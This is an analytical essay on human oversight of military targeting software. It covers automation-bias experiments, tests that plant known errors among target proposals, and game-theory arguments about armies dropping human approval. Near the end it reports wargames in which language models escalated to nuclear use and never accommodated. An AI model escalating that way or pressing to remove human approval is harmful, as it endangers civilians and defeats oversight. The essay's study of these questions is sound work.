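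The DASH 3 figures show how an officer working with software can do worse than the software alone. Suppose the software produces 100 plans, of which 97 are viable. An officer reviews them, wrongly rejects one in ten of the good plans and catches half of the bad ones. On average, she approves 87.3 good plans and rejects about 11 plans in total. If she replaces the rejected plans with her own, and 48 percent of hers are viable, the team ends up with about 93 good plans, four fewer than the software alone. If she asks the software for new plans instead, and 97 percent of those are viable, the team gets about 98. She reviews the plans equally well in both cases, but the team does better when the software writes the replacements.

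People can no longer improve a chess computer's play, partly because they see the same board as the computer. Chess also suits computers because the rules never change, the result is clear, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times. Some tactical tasks resemble chess in these ways much more than others do.

| Task | How much it resembles chess | What a person might add |
|---|---|---|
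| Manoeuvring in a close dogfight | A lot, if sensors track the enemy well | Little beyond deciding whether to fight |
| Matching weapons to an agreed list of targets | A lot, if the list and stocks are correct | News the software lacks, such as a damaged runway |
| Identifying an approaching aircraft | Only partly, because data may be missing or false | A radio call, a flight schedule, another ship's view |
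| Deciding whether to attack a launcher beside a farmhouse | Very little, because there is no agreed score | A judgment about whether the attack is worth the harm |

Software has done best at the first two tasks, in AlphaDogfight and DASH. In the third, a person helps if she has information that the software lacks, as the sailors on the USS Sides did when they recognised an airliner. An operator who sees only the software's label is in much the same position as a chess player overruling a better program. In the last task, people first have to decide what counts as success.

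An F-22 pilot therefore gives up little by letting a wingman's software handle the turning and the timing of a shot. She would give up much more by letting it decide which aircraft are hostile, because she might have caught a mistake using her own radar, the radio and her knowledge of the plan.

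## Testing whether the human really decides

A pilot may miss a wingman's mistake even when she could catch it with her own radar. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people notice that software is wrong, first with students and pilots in flight simulators and more recently with soldiers. The results vary too much from task to task for an army to apply their figures, but it can use their method of planting known errors.

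### Students and pilots with a faulty assistant

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the set-up in detail. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol centred on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge moved into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and the button to press for each. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong.

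The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of them. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Psychologists call missing an event an error of omission and following a wrong instruction an error of commission.

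The aid still reduced total errors. Students who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for those without it. For a weapon, the comparison also depends on how serious each error is, since overlooking a launcher and attacking a bus are not equally bad.

The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94 percent of events and gave correct instructions at the same rate, but they guessed about 82 percent for each. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors. The students made these errors even though they had been told that the aid could be wrong and believed it, so giving officers the same warning about their software is weak protection.

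*Safety in Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes a related simulation in which pilots did no better. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system falsely reported a fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards the pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They may have been less careless than they seem, because shutting down an engine can be the cautious choice if the aircraft flies safely without it. But their answers were a poor guide to their behaviour, and a force that interviews its reviewers about how they check targets could easily be misled in the same way.

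### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

The largest experiment on a military task involved the general public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge the shape of the wings and tail, which were partly hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

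Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle group to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. The differences between the groups are fairly small, though, and a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right.

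*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Both groups did the same task. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all these rounds, including those where the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and the public nearly one time in five, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

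Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the experimenters described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. West Point teaches its students about AI, which may explain both results, but the cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point. They also got 77 percent of practice answers right, compared with 52 percent for the public, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier.

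Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people distrusted the software much more often than they trusted it too much. The 45 percent is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the software agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept a correct answer in those rounds were not rejecting the advice. The paper describes the analysis as covering advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44 percent of them, would produce about 520 rounds with advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet, and the analysis contains 516.

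In the most realistic experiment, conducted in Israel for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants read about possible strikes and decided whether to approve them. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

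The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence on whether they would catch the machine's mistakes, because the experiment compared two sources of information and did not measure how often participants spotted a wrong target. An officer can trust software slightly less than she trusts a colleague and still miss most of the errors either one makes.

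Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. But the survey measured attitudes, which may not predict behavior, since the pilots who shut down their engines did so despite having sensible attitudes.

### How far the results apply to combat

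The students in Skitka's study followed 65 percent of wrong instructions, while the cadets followed about 8 percent of wrong advice. Training may explain some of the gap, but differences between the tasks probably matter more.

The students' aid was right most of the time, but the cadets' adviser was wrong in about half the rounds. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that reported more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer whose software has been right 98 times in a row is therefore probably more like the students than the cadets. The students also had a joystick task that took up most of their attention, as handling several drones would for an operator.

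The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they heard the AI's, so each had her own judgment to defend. But someone reviewing a target list usually sees the software's label first, then looks at a picture that already has a box around the "launcher".

None of these experiments included weeks of repetitive work, lack of sleep, danger, or a commander waiting for more targets. People may also behave better when they know a researcher is watching. A reader of Schneier's blog post about the Israeli experiment, *AI for Military Support* (2026), raised this possibility because the result seemed so different from press accounts of 20-second approvals in Gaza.

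Both could be true if officers approved targets quickly because of their orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than individual bias. On their reading of later reporting, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. Even a sceptical officer would still approve bad targets under such orders, so training her to be more sceptical would change little.

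### What a real decision requires

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that requiring an operator somewhere in the kill chain is too loose a standard. A stricter standard has to explain what control is.

The most influential philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018). It adapts a theory of free will called guidance control, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that is her own and that responds to reasons (summarised in *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu, 2025). The paper turns this theory into two conditions for controlling a machine.

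The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a bus pulls up beside the launcher, the attack should stop. The software might detect the bus, or an officer might see it and call off the munition. If neither can happen, the system fails the condition even if an officer pressed a key to approve the attack.

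Tracing requires that one can follow the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of doctors' attitudes to decision software, quotes a fuller wording, under which that person needs "a proper moral understanding" of what the system does. A signature is therefore not enough. Suppose a technician and an officer have both signed. The technician knows that the software confuses launchers with pipe lorries, and the officer knows that pipe lorries use this road. If nobody knows both facts, nobody understands the danger.

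The two conditions apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines, so a supervised weapon could meet them without a person approving each shot. They do not settle whose reasons the system should follow if the commander and the lawyer disagree. They are also too abstract for an inspector visiting the brigade to audit easily. Jungherr and colleagues say that a person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in, and be held responsible. For an officer who reviews proposed targets, these requirements amount to four things an inspector can check.

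| What the officer needs | How to check | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Turn off the screen and ask her what the target is and who is near it | She can only repeat the software's score |
| Time | Compare her time per target with what a careful check takes in a trial | Easy and difficult targets take her the same few seconds |
| Authority to refuse | Find out what happened after her last ten refusals | Superiors overruled her, or asked her to justify refusals but never approvals |
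| Independent evidence | Follow each source back to its origin | Every source leads to the entry the software used |

Independent evidence is the easiest of these to overlook, as the reporting on the Minab school suggests. Authority to refuse has to cover more than mistakes. Armies have often held back from attacking lawful targets for moral or practical reasons, and an officer who may refuse only when the software has misidentified something cannot exercise that restraint. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany argue that software erodes this restraint by producing so many lawful targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a traditional process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, about 180 times as many. Among other things, he and Shany propose presuming that a software-assisted strike is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. Shereshevsky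 describes the argument as theoretical, and it is unclear whether an army without the software would destroy much less.

### Planting errors among the proposals

The share of proposals that reviewers reject is very weak evidence that their review is real, though officials sometimes cite it for that purpose. Suppose software sends each of three reviewers 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Share of all proposals rejected | Wrong among those approved |
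|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 12% | 8.0% |
| Careful | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| Rejects at random | 12 of 100 | 108 of 900 | 12% | 10% |

All three reviewers reject about one proposal in eight. The careful reviewer removes most of the errors and the weak one removes some. The third does no better than chance, so her approved list contains the same share of errors as the original. If the brigade makes 60 attacks a day from these lists, one or two will be wrong with the careful reviewer, about five with the weak one, and about six with the third.

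The brigade can't tell these reviewers apart unless it knows which proposals were wrong, and in war it may never find out. It can work around this by planting known errors among the proposals. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary luggage. Skitka's experiment was in effect such a test, with 12 planted failures among 100 events.

A team outside the reviewing office should prepare the errors and base them on mistakes the software could make. One might be a school that an old database entry lists as a barracks, another a lorry full of pipes identified as a target with a score of 94 percent, and another a building identified as a target by three reports that all copied the same source. The format, confidence score and deadline should match those of real proposals. The team should also include proposals it knows are correct, because a reviewer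 could otherwise catch every error by rejecting everything.

Targets planted to test reviewers must never reach a weapon. The safest test is an exercise that uses recorded data and matches the pace and hours of real operations. A force could also plant errors in a target list that it reviews months before any strike, provided a separate office removes them afterwards. Planting errors during live operations is much riskier, because failing to remove one planted school could kill the children in it.

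A test with 20 planted errors measures a reviewer's catch rate only roughly. If she catches 6, the best estimate of her rate is 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 54 percent. For a reviewer who catches 16, the interval is about 56 to 94 percent, so 20 errors are enough to distinguish a weak reviewer from a careful one. They are also enough to expose rubber-stamping, since a reviewer who catches none probably has a true rate below 17 percent. Measuring moderate improvements takes more planted errors. With 60 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to roughly 24 to 37 percent. If one proposal in 50 is a plant and each reviewer handles 100 proposals a day, ten reviewers would together see 200 planted errors in ten days.

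Planting many more errors would make the test faster but would spoil it, because reviewers who expect an error on every other screen look harder than they would in war. Real errors are also so rare that most of a careful reviewer's refusals may be mistakes. If only ten of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and she catches eight of them but also rejects about 50 that are right, six out of seven of her refusals are mistakes. A commander who sees only the targets he lost may press her to refuse less, and she would need the test results to resist him.

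A test built from bad proposals covers only errors of commission. A 2026 War on the Rocks article about a "triage trap" argues that AI-assisted work can narrow a commander's options long before she knows she had a choice. With ordinary automation bias, she sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight. To test for errors of omission, the team can, for example, remove the marker for a clinic beside a real target, or take a known launcher off the list, and see whether anyone notices. The students in Skitka's experiment missed 41 percent of the events their aid did not announce, so a force should expect poor results at first.

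### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some evidence suggests that training helps, depending on what it teaches. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same flight task, some alone and some in pairs, with three kinds of instruction. Students who were told they could check the aid's instructions followed 64 percent of the wrong ones. Those who were told they must check followed 55 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group learned what omission and commission errors are, how people come to make them and how to avoid them. They followed 43 percent, a useful but partial improvement. No version of the training reduced omissions.

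Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference. This is a reason to doubt that a software company's pop-up reminding officers to exercise their judgment would work.

Adding a second person made no difference either. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as students working alone. One reason may be that people try less hard when they share a job. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which groups of three watching for flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone. Her pairs also shared one display, and the second student had arithmetic problems to solve. The result therefore suggests that adding a second officer who looks at the same file would not help, but it doesn't show whether a second officer with different evidence would.

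Adding a second independent reviewer can help considerably, but it doesn't make up for a lack of care. If two weak reviewers judge separately and either can block a strike, together they catch 51 of the 100 wrong proposals in the earlier example. They also reject 19 percent of the right ones. Errors make up 6.3 percent of the proposals they approve, compared with 8.0 percent for one weak reviewer and 2.3 percent for one careful reviewer.

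None of these experiments tested a forced delay such as the five seconds that ARI wants Congress to require. A delay can help only if the officer has something to look at during it. Disabling the approval key until she has opened a recent picture of the target seems more promising than a timer, although a tired officer could open the picture without looking at it.

The evidence on displayed uncertainty is mixed. Cadets relied less on an adviser described as still in testing, as they should, but the comparable public sample did not. These descriptions applied to the adviser as a whole, not to individual targets. A score for each target can help if it is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten targets marked "90 percent" turn out to be right. It cannot reflect an error that the software has no evidence of, such as an out-of-date database entry.

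Explanations of the software's recommendations can help reviewers or mislead them. According to the abstract Schneier reproduces, explanations reduced Israeli participants' aversion to the software and led them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. But being more willing to approve a recommendation is an improvement only when the recommendation is right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The review favoured designs that make users check the output independently. A force can test this on its own software by planting the same errors with and without explanations, and keeping the explanations if they help reviewers catch more.

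After a decision, a log of which pictures an officer opened, how long she spent and what the software showed her would let an investigator distinguish a hurried approval from a reasonable mistake. The investigator might also find that no one in the office ever opens the source documents. Logs do not help a reviewer while she is deciding, and these experiments did not test whether keeping them makes people more careful.

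Another plausible remedy is to ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the software's. The aircraft experiments did this with everyone, so they don't show how people would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first. Asking first also gives up some of the software's speed. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that AI will take over technical details and free people for larger questions, such as whether a strike is lawful. If that happens, reviewers should have time to form their own judgment on at least the difficult targets.

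### Whether anyone can oversee a model they do not understand

Some critics think all of this misses the real difficulty, which is that nobody can follow a modern AI model's reasoning. A War on the Rocks article about AI that devises strategies calls this an "AI-command dilemma" and argues that the more creative such a system is, the less people can understand it, and that tools for explaining AI have limits. A commander who cannot tell why the software recommends something would then have no basis for trusting or overruling it.

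For many tactical decisions, the person deciding can check a proposal without understanding how the software produced it. If the software marks a launcher, a drone's camera can show whether one is there. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. Keating suggests he is the sort of person people imagine when they ask for a human in the loop. Petrov reached his decision without working out what had gone wrong inside the computer. He thought a real attack would begin with far more missiles than the few reported, and ground radar had not confirmed any.

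This reply fails when the reviewer has no other evidence to look at. Suppose software scores a man 85 out of 100 as a likely militant because of patterns in his phone records. The reviewer has the score and the same records, but cannot tell which patterns produced the score. If 10 percent of such proposals are wrong and she cannot distinguish them from the rest, 10 percent of her approvals will be wrong however long she takes. Unless she has separate evidence about the man, such as a witness or a period of surveillance, the software has in practice chosen him.

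A good record in tests can justify some trust in a system that nobody understands, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But the record applies to conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy will try to change those conditions. Such a record is also easier to build for software that identifies vehicles, because someone can go and check the answer, than for software that proposes plans, whose merits may still be disputed after the battle. Lack of understanding is therefore a much stronger objection to AI strategists than to software that finds launchers.

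### Whether the human is there to take the blame

A more cynical explanation for keeping a person at the approval button is that an army needs someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several famous accidents in automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers. This can happen by accident or by design.

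The description closely fits some military cases, including the recommendation to reprimand a Patriot officer who had used the system as the Army had set it up, and it could fit more in future. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide and is responsible for AI recommendations that she did not build or review and cannot fully audit. Keating adds that as systems become more automated, total errors fall but the share attributable to humans rises. Investigators who look at the last person to touch the controls will therefore find human error in a growing share of cases.

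Defenders of the arrangement can reply that an officer who expects to answer for a killing has a reason to check carefully. But as with "blank check" responsibility, accepting the blame doesn't give her more time or evidence to check with.

The objection also doesn't justify removing the reviewer. Even the weak reviewer in the example stopped 30 of 100 wrong proposals, and without her the brigade would carry out those attacks too. Elish's argument instead undermines the habit of holding her responsible for the other 70.

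Planted errors can help to divide that responsibility fairly. If tests show the commander that officers in this post catch only 30 percent of errors at the pace he has set, and he keeps to that pace, he should answer for the results. Comparing reviewers also helps. If all ten miss the same planted school, the likely cause is the display, the data or the schedule. If only one misses it, there is more reason to look at how that officer works. A force that used the scores only to discipline individuals would recreate the crumple zone, and would probably teach its reviewers to reject anything that looked like a plant.

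## Judging whether human control will last under military competition

A force may stop using human reviewers even after finding that they catch most planted errors, if it believes that waiting for them will lose the war. The argument is that an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not, so every army will eventually stop waiting. Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, came close to saying this in the Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* in May 2026. He said there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces need to be able to remove the human when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

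### The argument as a game

Suppose two rival forces, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approval for one type of attack. A force that removes approval while its rival keeps it gains a speed advantage of s, and its rival loses the same amount. A force that removes approval also suffers harm e from machine errors that a person would have caught. If both remove approval, the speed advantages cancel, but each still suffers e. The table gives A's result and then B's, compared with both keeping approval.

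| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −s, s − e |
| A removes approval | s − e, −s | −e, −e |

If B keeps approval, A gains s − e by removing it. If B has removed it, A loses s by keeping approval but only e by removing it, so removal is again better by s − e. Whenever s exceeds e, each side therefore does better by removing approval, whatever the other does. With s = 5 and e = 2, each hopes to gain 3, but both end up at −2, when they would have stayed at 0 if both had kept approval.

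Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test problems for AI models, includes a version in which a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous strike drones. The minister does best by racing ahead while the rival keeps to the limits, and worst by keeping to them while the rival races ahead. Both sides do worse if they both race than if they both keep to the limits.

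That problem depends on an assumed ranking of outcomes, and so does the claim that all armies will drop approval. With s = 2 and e = 5, a force loses 3 by removing approval, whether or not its rival has done so. A faster rival still puts the force at a disadvantage, but removing approval too would leave it worse off, so no treaty is needed to keep people involved.

The two numbers vary by type of attack. The Cipher Brief limits the competition argument to a specific class of decisions and calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. The value of e is small for a wrong software patch, which can often be undone, but not for a strike on the wrong lorry, which is irreversible.

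### What raises and lowers the two numbers

Suppose the brigade and its enemy are hunting each other's rocket launchers. Over a month, the brigade's four-minute reviews let five enemy launchers each fire one more salvo, and each salvo kills two soldiers, so removing the reviews would save ten lives (s = 10). Without reviews, the munitions would hit two of the brigade's own vehicles and kill the three soldiers in each (e = 6), so removing the reviews would save four lives overall. But if an officer can review each target while the munition is on its way, s falls almost to zero, and if the munitions hit four of the brigade's vehicles instead of two, e rises to 12. In either case, removing the reviews would lose more lives than it saves.

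| | Higher when | Lower when |
|---|---|---|
| s, the speed advantage | Whoever fires first survives, jamming cuts the link, or there are too few reviewers | The target stays put, review overlaps with flight, or the force can absorb a first blow |
| e, the cost of errors | The software is in unfamiliar surroundings, the enemy deceives it, or friendly forces are nearby | Testing matched the real conditions and the area is nearly empty |

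Errors can increase suddenly when a force uses its software somewhere new. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly over Russia or Germany and give no warning. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose by deceiving the software, and has a stronger reason to try if nobody checks the results.

The game counts only the harm that the force itself bears. If its munitions kill 20 civilians in another country and nobody holds it responsible, those deaths add nothing to e, and the force can benefit from removing human control even when the total harm far exceeds the military gain. Courts, allies and voters can change this by making the force bear more of the harm it causes.

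The value of firing first also depends on how well a side could fight after being hit. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed if they are confident they could retaliate after an attack. The same reasoning should apply on a smaller scale. A brigade that hides and disperses its launchers loses less by shooting second, so taking four minutes for review is less risky.

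### Signs that governments are loosening control

Carns insisted that his remarks were consistent with Britain's existing rule on human involvement, which is vague enough for him to argue that. But Britain told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop weapons that operate without such involvement, and in February 2026 it began reviewing its regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems. Carns asked for an option rather than a general change of practice. Still, a force that builds the option has already taken most of the steps needed to remove people, and it would probably decide to use it in a crisis, with little time for debate. Other NATO countries are debating looser limits, according to Semafor.

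According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting in the April 2026 US targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI, along with speed, as reasons why US forces may need completely autonomous systems. Under the same doctrine, the military should avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix includes the statement that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions "significant", but outsiders cannot easily judge how much the wording has changed because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

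The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command is less direct evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star command that would supply drones and robots to all the armed services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He seems to have meant the process for buying weapons, since he then discussed cheap computing and commercial manufacturing.

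The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team setting it up, Project Agincourt, wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The president can create the command himself, but the commander needs Senate confirmation, and the special budget and purchasing powers may require legislation, according to the National Law Review. The Senate committee's draft defence bill provides for a similar command with narrower purchasing powers and its own authority to run operational tests.

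The approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. An unmanned weapon can still have an operator who approves every attack, and the mission statement does not address approval. The greater risk is that the command will buy drones faster than the services can train people to supervise them. ARI warns that weapons programmes acquire political supporters and that forces come to depend on the weapons they have fielded. By fiscal 2028, the Army wants to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", a phrase that could cover anything from a robotic launcher to software that picks targets. Adding human approval after the Army has organised units around such weapons would be much harder than designing it in now.

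Much of the argument depends on what China and Russia will do, but their official documents offer little public evidence. China's 2017 AI plan aims for leadership in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body. That goal covers a whole industry and does not establish who will approve an attack. CNAS (2021) describes Chinese scholars writing about a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to control, and Americans writing about "hyperwar", a similar idea, but scholars in both countries may be describing something they fear.

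For Russia, captured hardware is more informative than documents. The V2U and Molniya drones without radios suggest that Russian forces already carry out some attacks in which nobody can intervene, although the Financial Times notes that the human role in attacks by Russia's better-known Lancet drone is unclear. Carns was probably right about at least some Russian attacks, but his claim is much more speculative if he also meant China.

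### Signs that forces will keep people involved

Commanders have a selfish reason to want control, because they need weapons that do what they order. Semafor reports that a top US special operations officer said troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend. The US Army's tighter control of Patriot missiles after the 2003 accidents is better evidence than such statements, which are easy to make.

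People in simulated crises have also been reluctant to hand control to AI. Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) describes a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in which participants played Chinese military leaders during a confrontation over Taiwan. They could switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of every ship in the region and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. All the groups kept it in human-in-the-loop mode, however dangerous the crisis became. But the participants were policy specialists in a Washington conference room, and officers under missile attack might choose differently. The script also had the system malfunction and kill Americans despite the setting, so choosing to require human approval did not guarantee that the system would wait for it.

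CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used crisis games from 2023 in which experienced players faced rivals with different levels of AI. The rival's level had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This result counts against the idea that leaders automatically react to an opponent's AI, but it doesn't show what they would buy after losing a battle to an opponent that used AI.

Friendly fire and diplomatic damage should raise e, though the force that made the mistake does not always suffer the consequences. On 7 May 2026, Ukrainian drones bound for a Russian port strayed into Latvia and hit an empty oil depot. Latvia's defence minister resigned (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026). His party then left the coalition, which reduced the government to 41 of parliament's 100 seats (Deutschlandfunk, *Verlust der Mehrheit*, 2026), and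 the prime minister resigned on 14 May.

Kyiv blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that jamming confused the drones and they locked on to the depot by themselves. If so, an autonomous function helped bring down a friendly government. Yet Ukraine suffered little. It apologised and offered help, and European Pravda's *Як інцидент з дронами ЗСУ повалив уряд Латвії* (2026) argued that the drones were largely a pretext for a break-up of the government that was already under way, and that Latvia was unlikely to reduce its support. A force has little reason to restrain its drones if its allies bear the consequences.

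For attacks on stationary targets, though, s is already close to zero. So far, officials have asked for the option to remove people from decisions more often than they have admitted using it.

### When two sides' machines react to each other

In the simple game, each force suffers only from its own errors, but two autonomous systems can turn a small error into a battle by reacting to each other. Suppose two navies let their ships return fire automatically. One navy's drone strays too close, and the other's ship shoots it down. The first navy's software treats the shot as an attack and fires at the ship, whose software fires back. Both systems are following their owners' rules. If each response takes two seconds, ten take 20 seconds. Police commanders took an average of 36 seconds over a dilemma. If a person added that much time by approving each response, ten would take more than six minutes,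 and somebody might use that time to order a ceasefire.

Keating cites the usual comparison, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones index down nearly 9 percent within minutes. The index recovered in less than an hour. Regulators can impose delays on every trader in a market, but nobody can impose them on every side in a war, as a witness told the UK Parliament. Another witness, James Black, added that escalation depends on safeguards and on how well each side understands the other, as well as on speed.

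Suppose this risk of an accidental battle adds 4 to each side's losses when both remove approval. With s = 5 and e = 2, a force whose rival has removed approval loses 5 by keeping its own and 6 by removing it, so it does better to keep approval. But if the rival keeps approval, removing it still gains 3. Game theorists call this "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side would like to remove approval first, to force the other to keep it.

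In a game of chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Michael Horowitz imagined President Kennedy making a similar move in the Cuban missile crisis by programming a system to fire on any Soviet ship that ran the American blockade. The threat might have been more credible because Kennedy could not have hesitated, but he would have had to trust the machine completely. The threat would have worked only if Soviet leaders believed the system was on.

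Players tried this kind of signal in a wargame that RAND, a US research organisation, ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the best-known study of escalation between autonomous systems. In the game, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during a joint exercise, and China only watched.

In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, China then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When that failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a large missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew.

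RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It judged the risk lowest when people make the decisions and machines are in the line of fire, and highest when machines decide and people are exposed. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but that arrangement left China with the initiative. This gives the competition argument some support.

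Judging by the record of moves, speed seems to have been only part of the problem. The Americans misunderstood the blockade, and China seems to have thought that destroying uncrewed machines carried little risk. This was also only one game, and different players might have stopped at the cargo ship. Other research is mixed. The Forge, an Australian defence website, contrasts Erik Lin-Greenberg's more reassuring findings on drones with a CNA report, based mostly on concepts rather than cases, that predicts automated systems will escalate conflicts.

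Newer games use language models as players. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models faced seven crisis scenarios, choosing from a ladder of 30 moves that included proposing a ceasefire and attacking a capital with nuclear weapons. None ever chose accommodation or surrender, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the simulations.

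League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the game gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference explains the result. They also warn that running the same model a thousand times measures its bias precisely but does not remove it.

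Language models choosing a national strategy are very different from an interceptor choosing a drone, so we can't use either study to predict what the two navies' ships would do. League and Dawson's result still suggests testing weapons with the goals and limits they would have in war, because a system that behaves cautiously without a goal may behave differently when given one.

### Limits that could hold without trust

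Some limits are worth keeping even if the rival ignores them. Where e exceeds s, a force should keep human approval in its own interest. Elsewhere, it can reduce s by training more reviewers, protecting its radio links and hiding its units.

A force could also give its weapons a circuit breaker. In the naval example, a ship's software might fire up to three times at the other side's ships before a person has to restart it. If both navies did this, the exchange would end after six shots at most. If only one did, the exchange would probably still stop soon, because the other side's software would have no new launches to answer. The limit should not apply to shots at incoming missiles, or the ship would be defenceless after the third.

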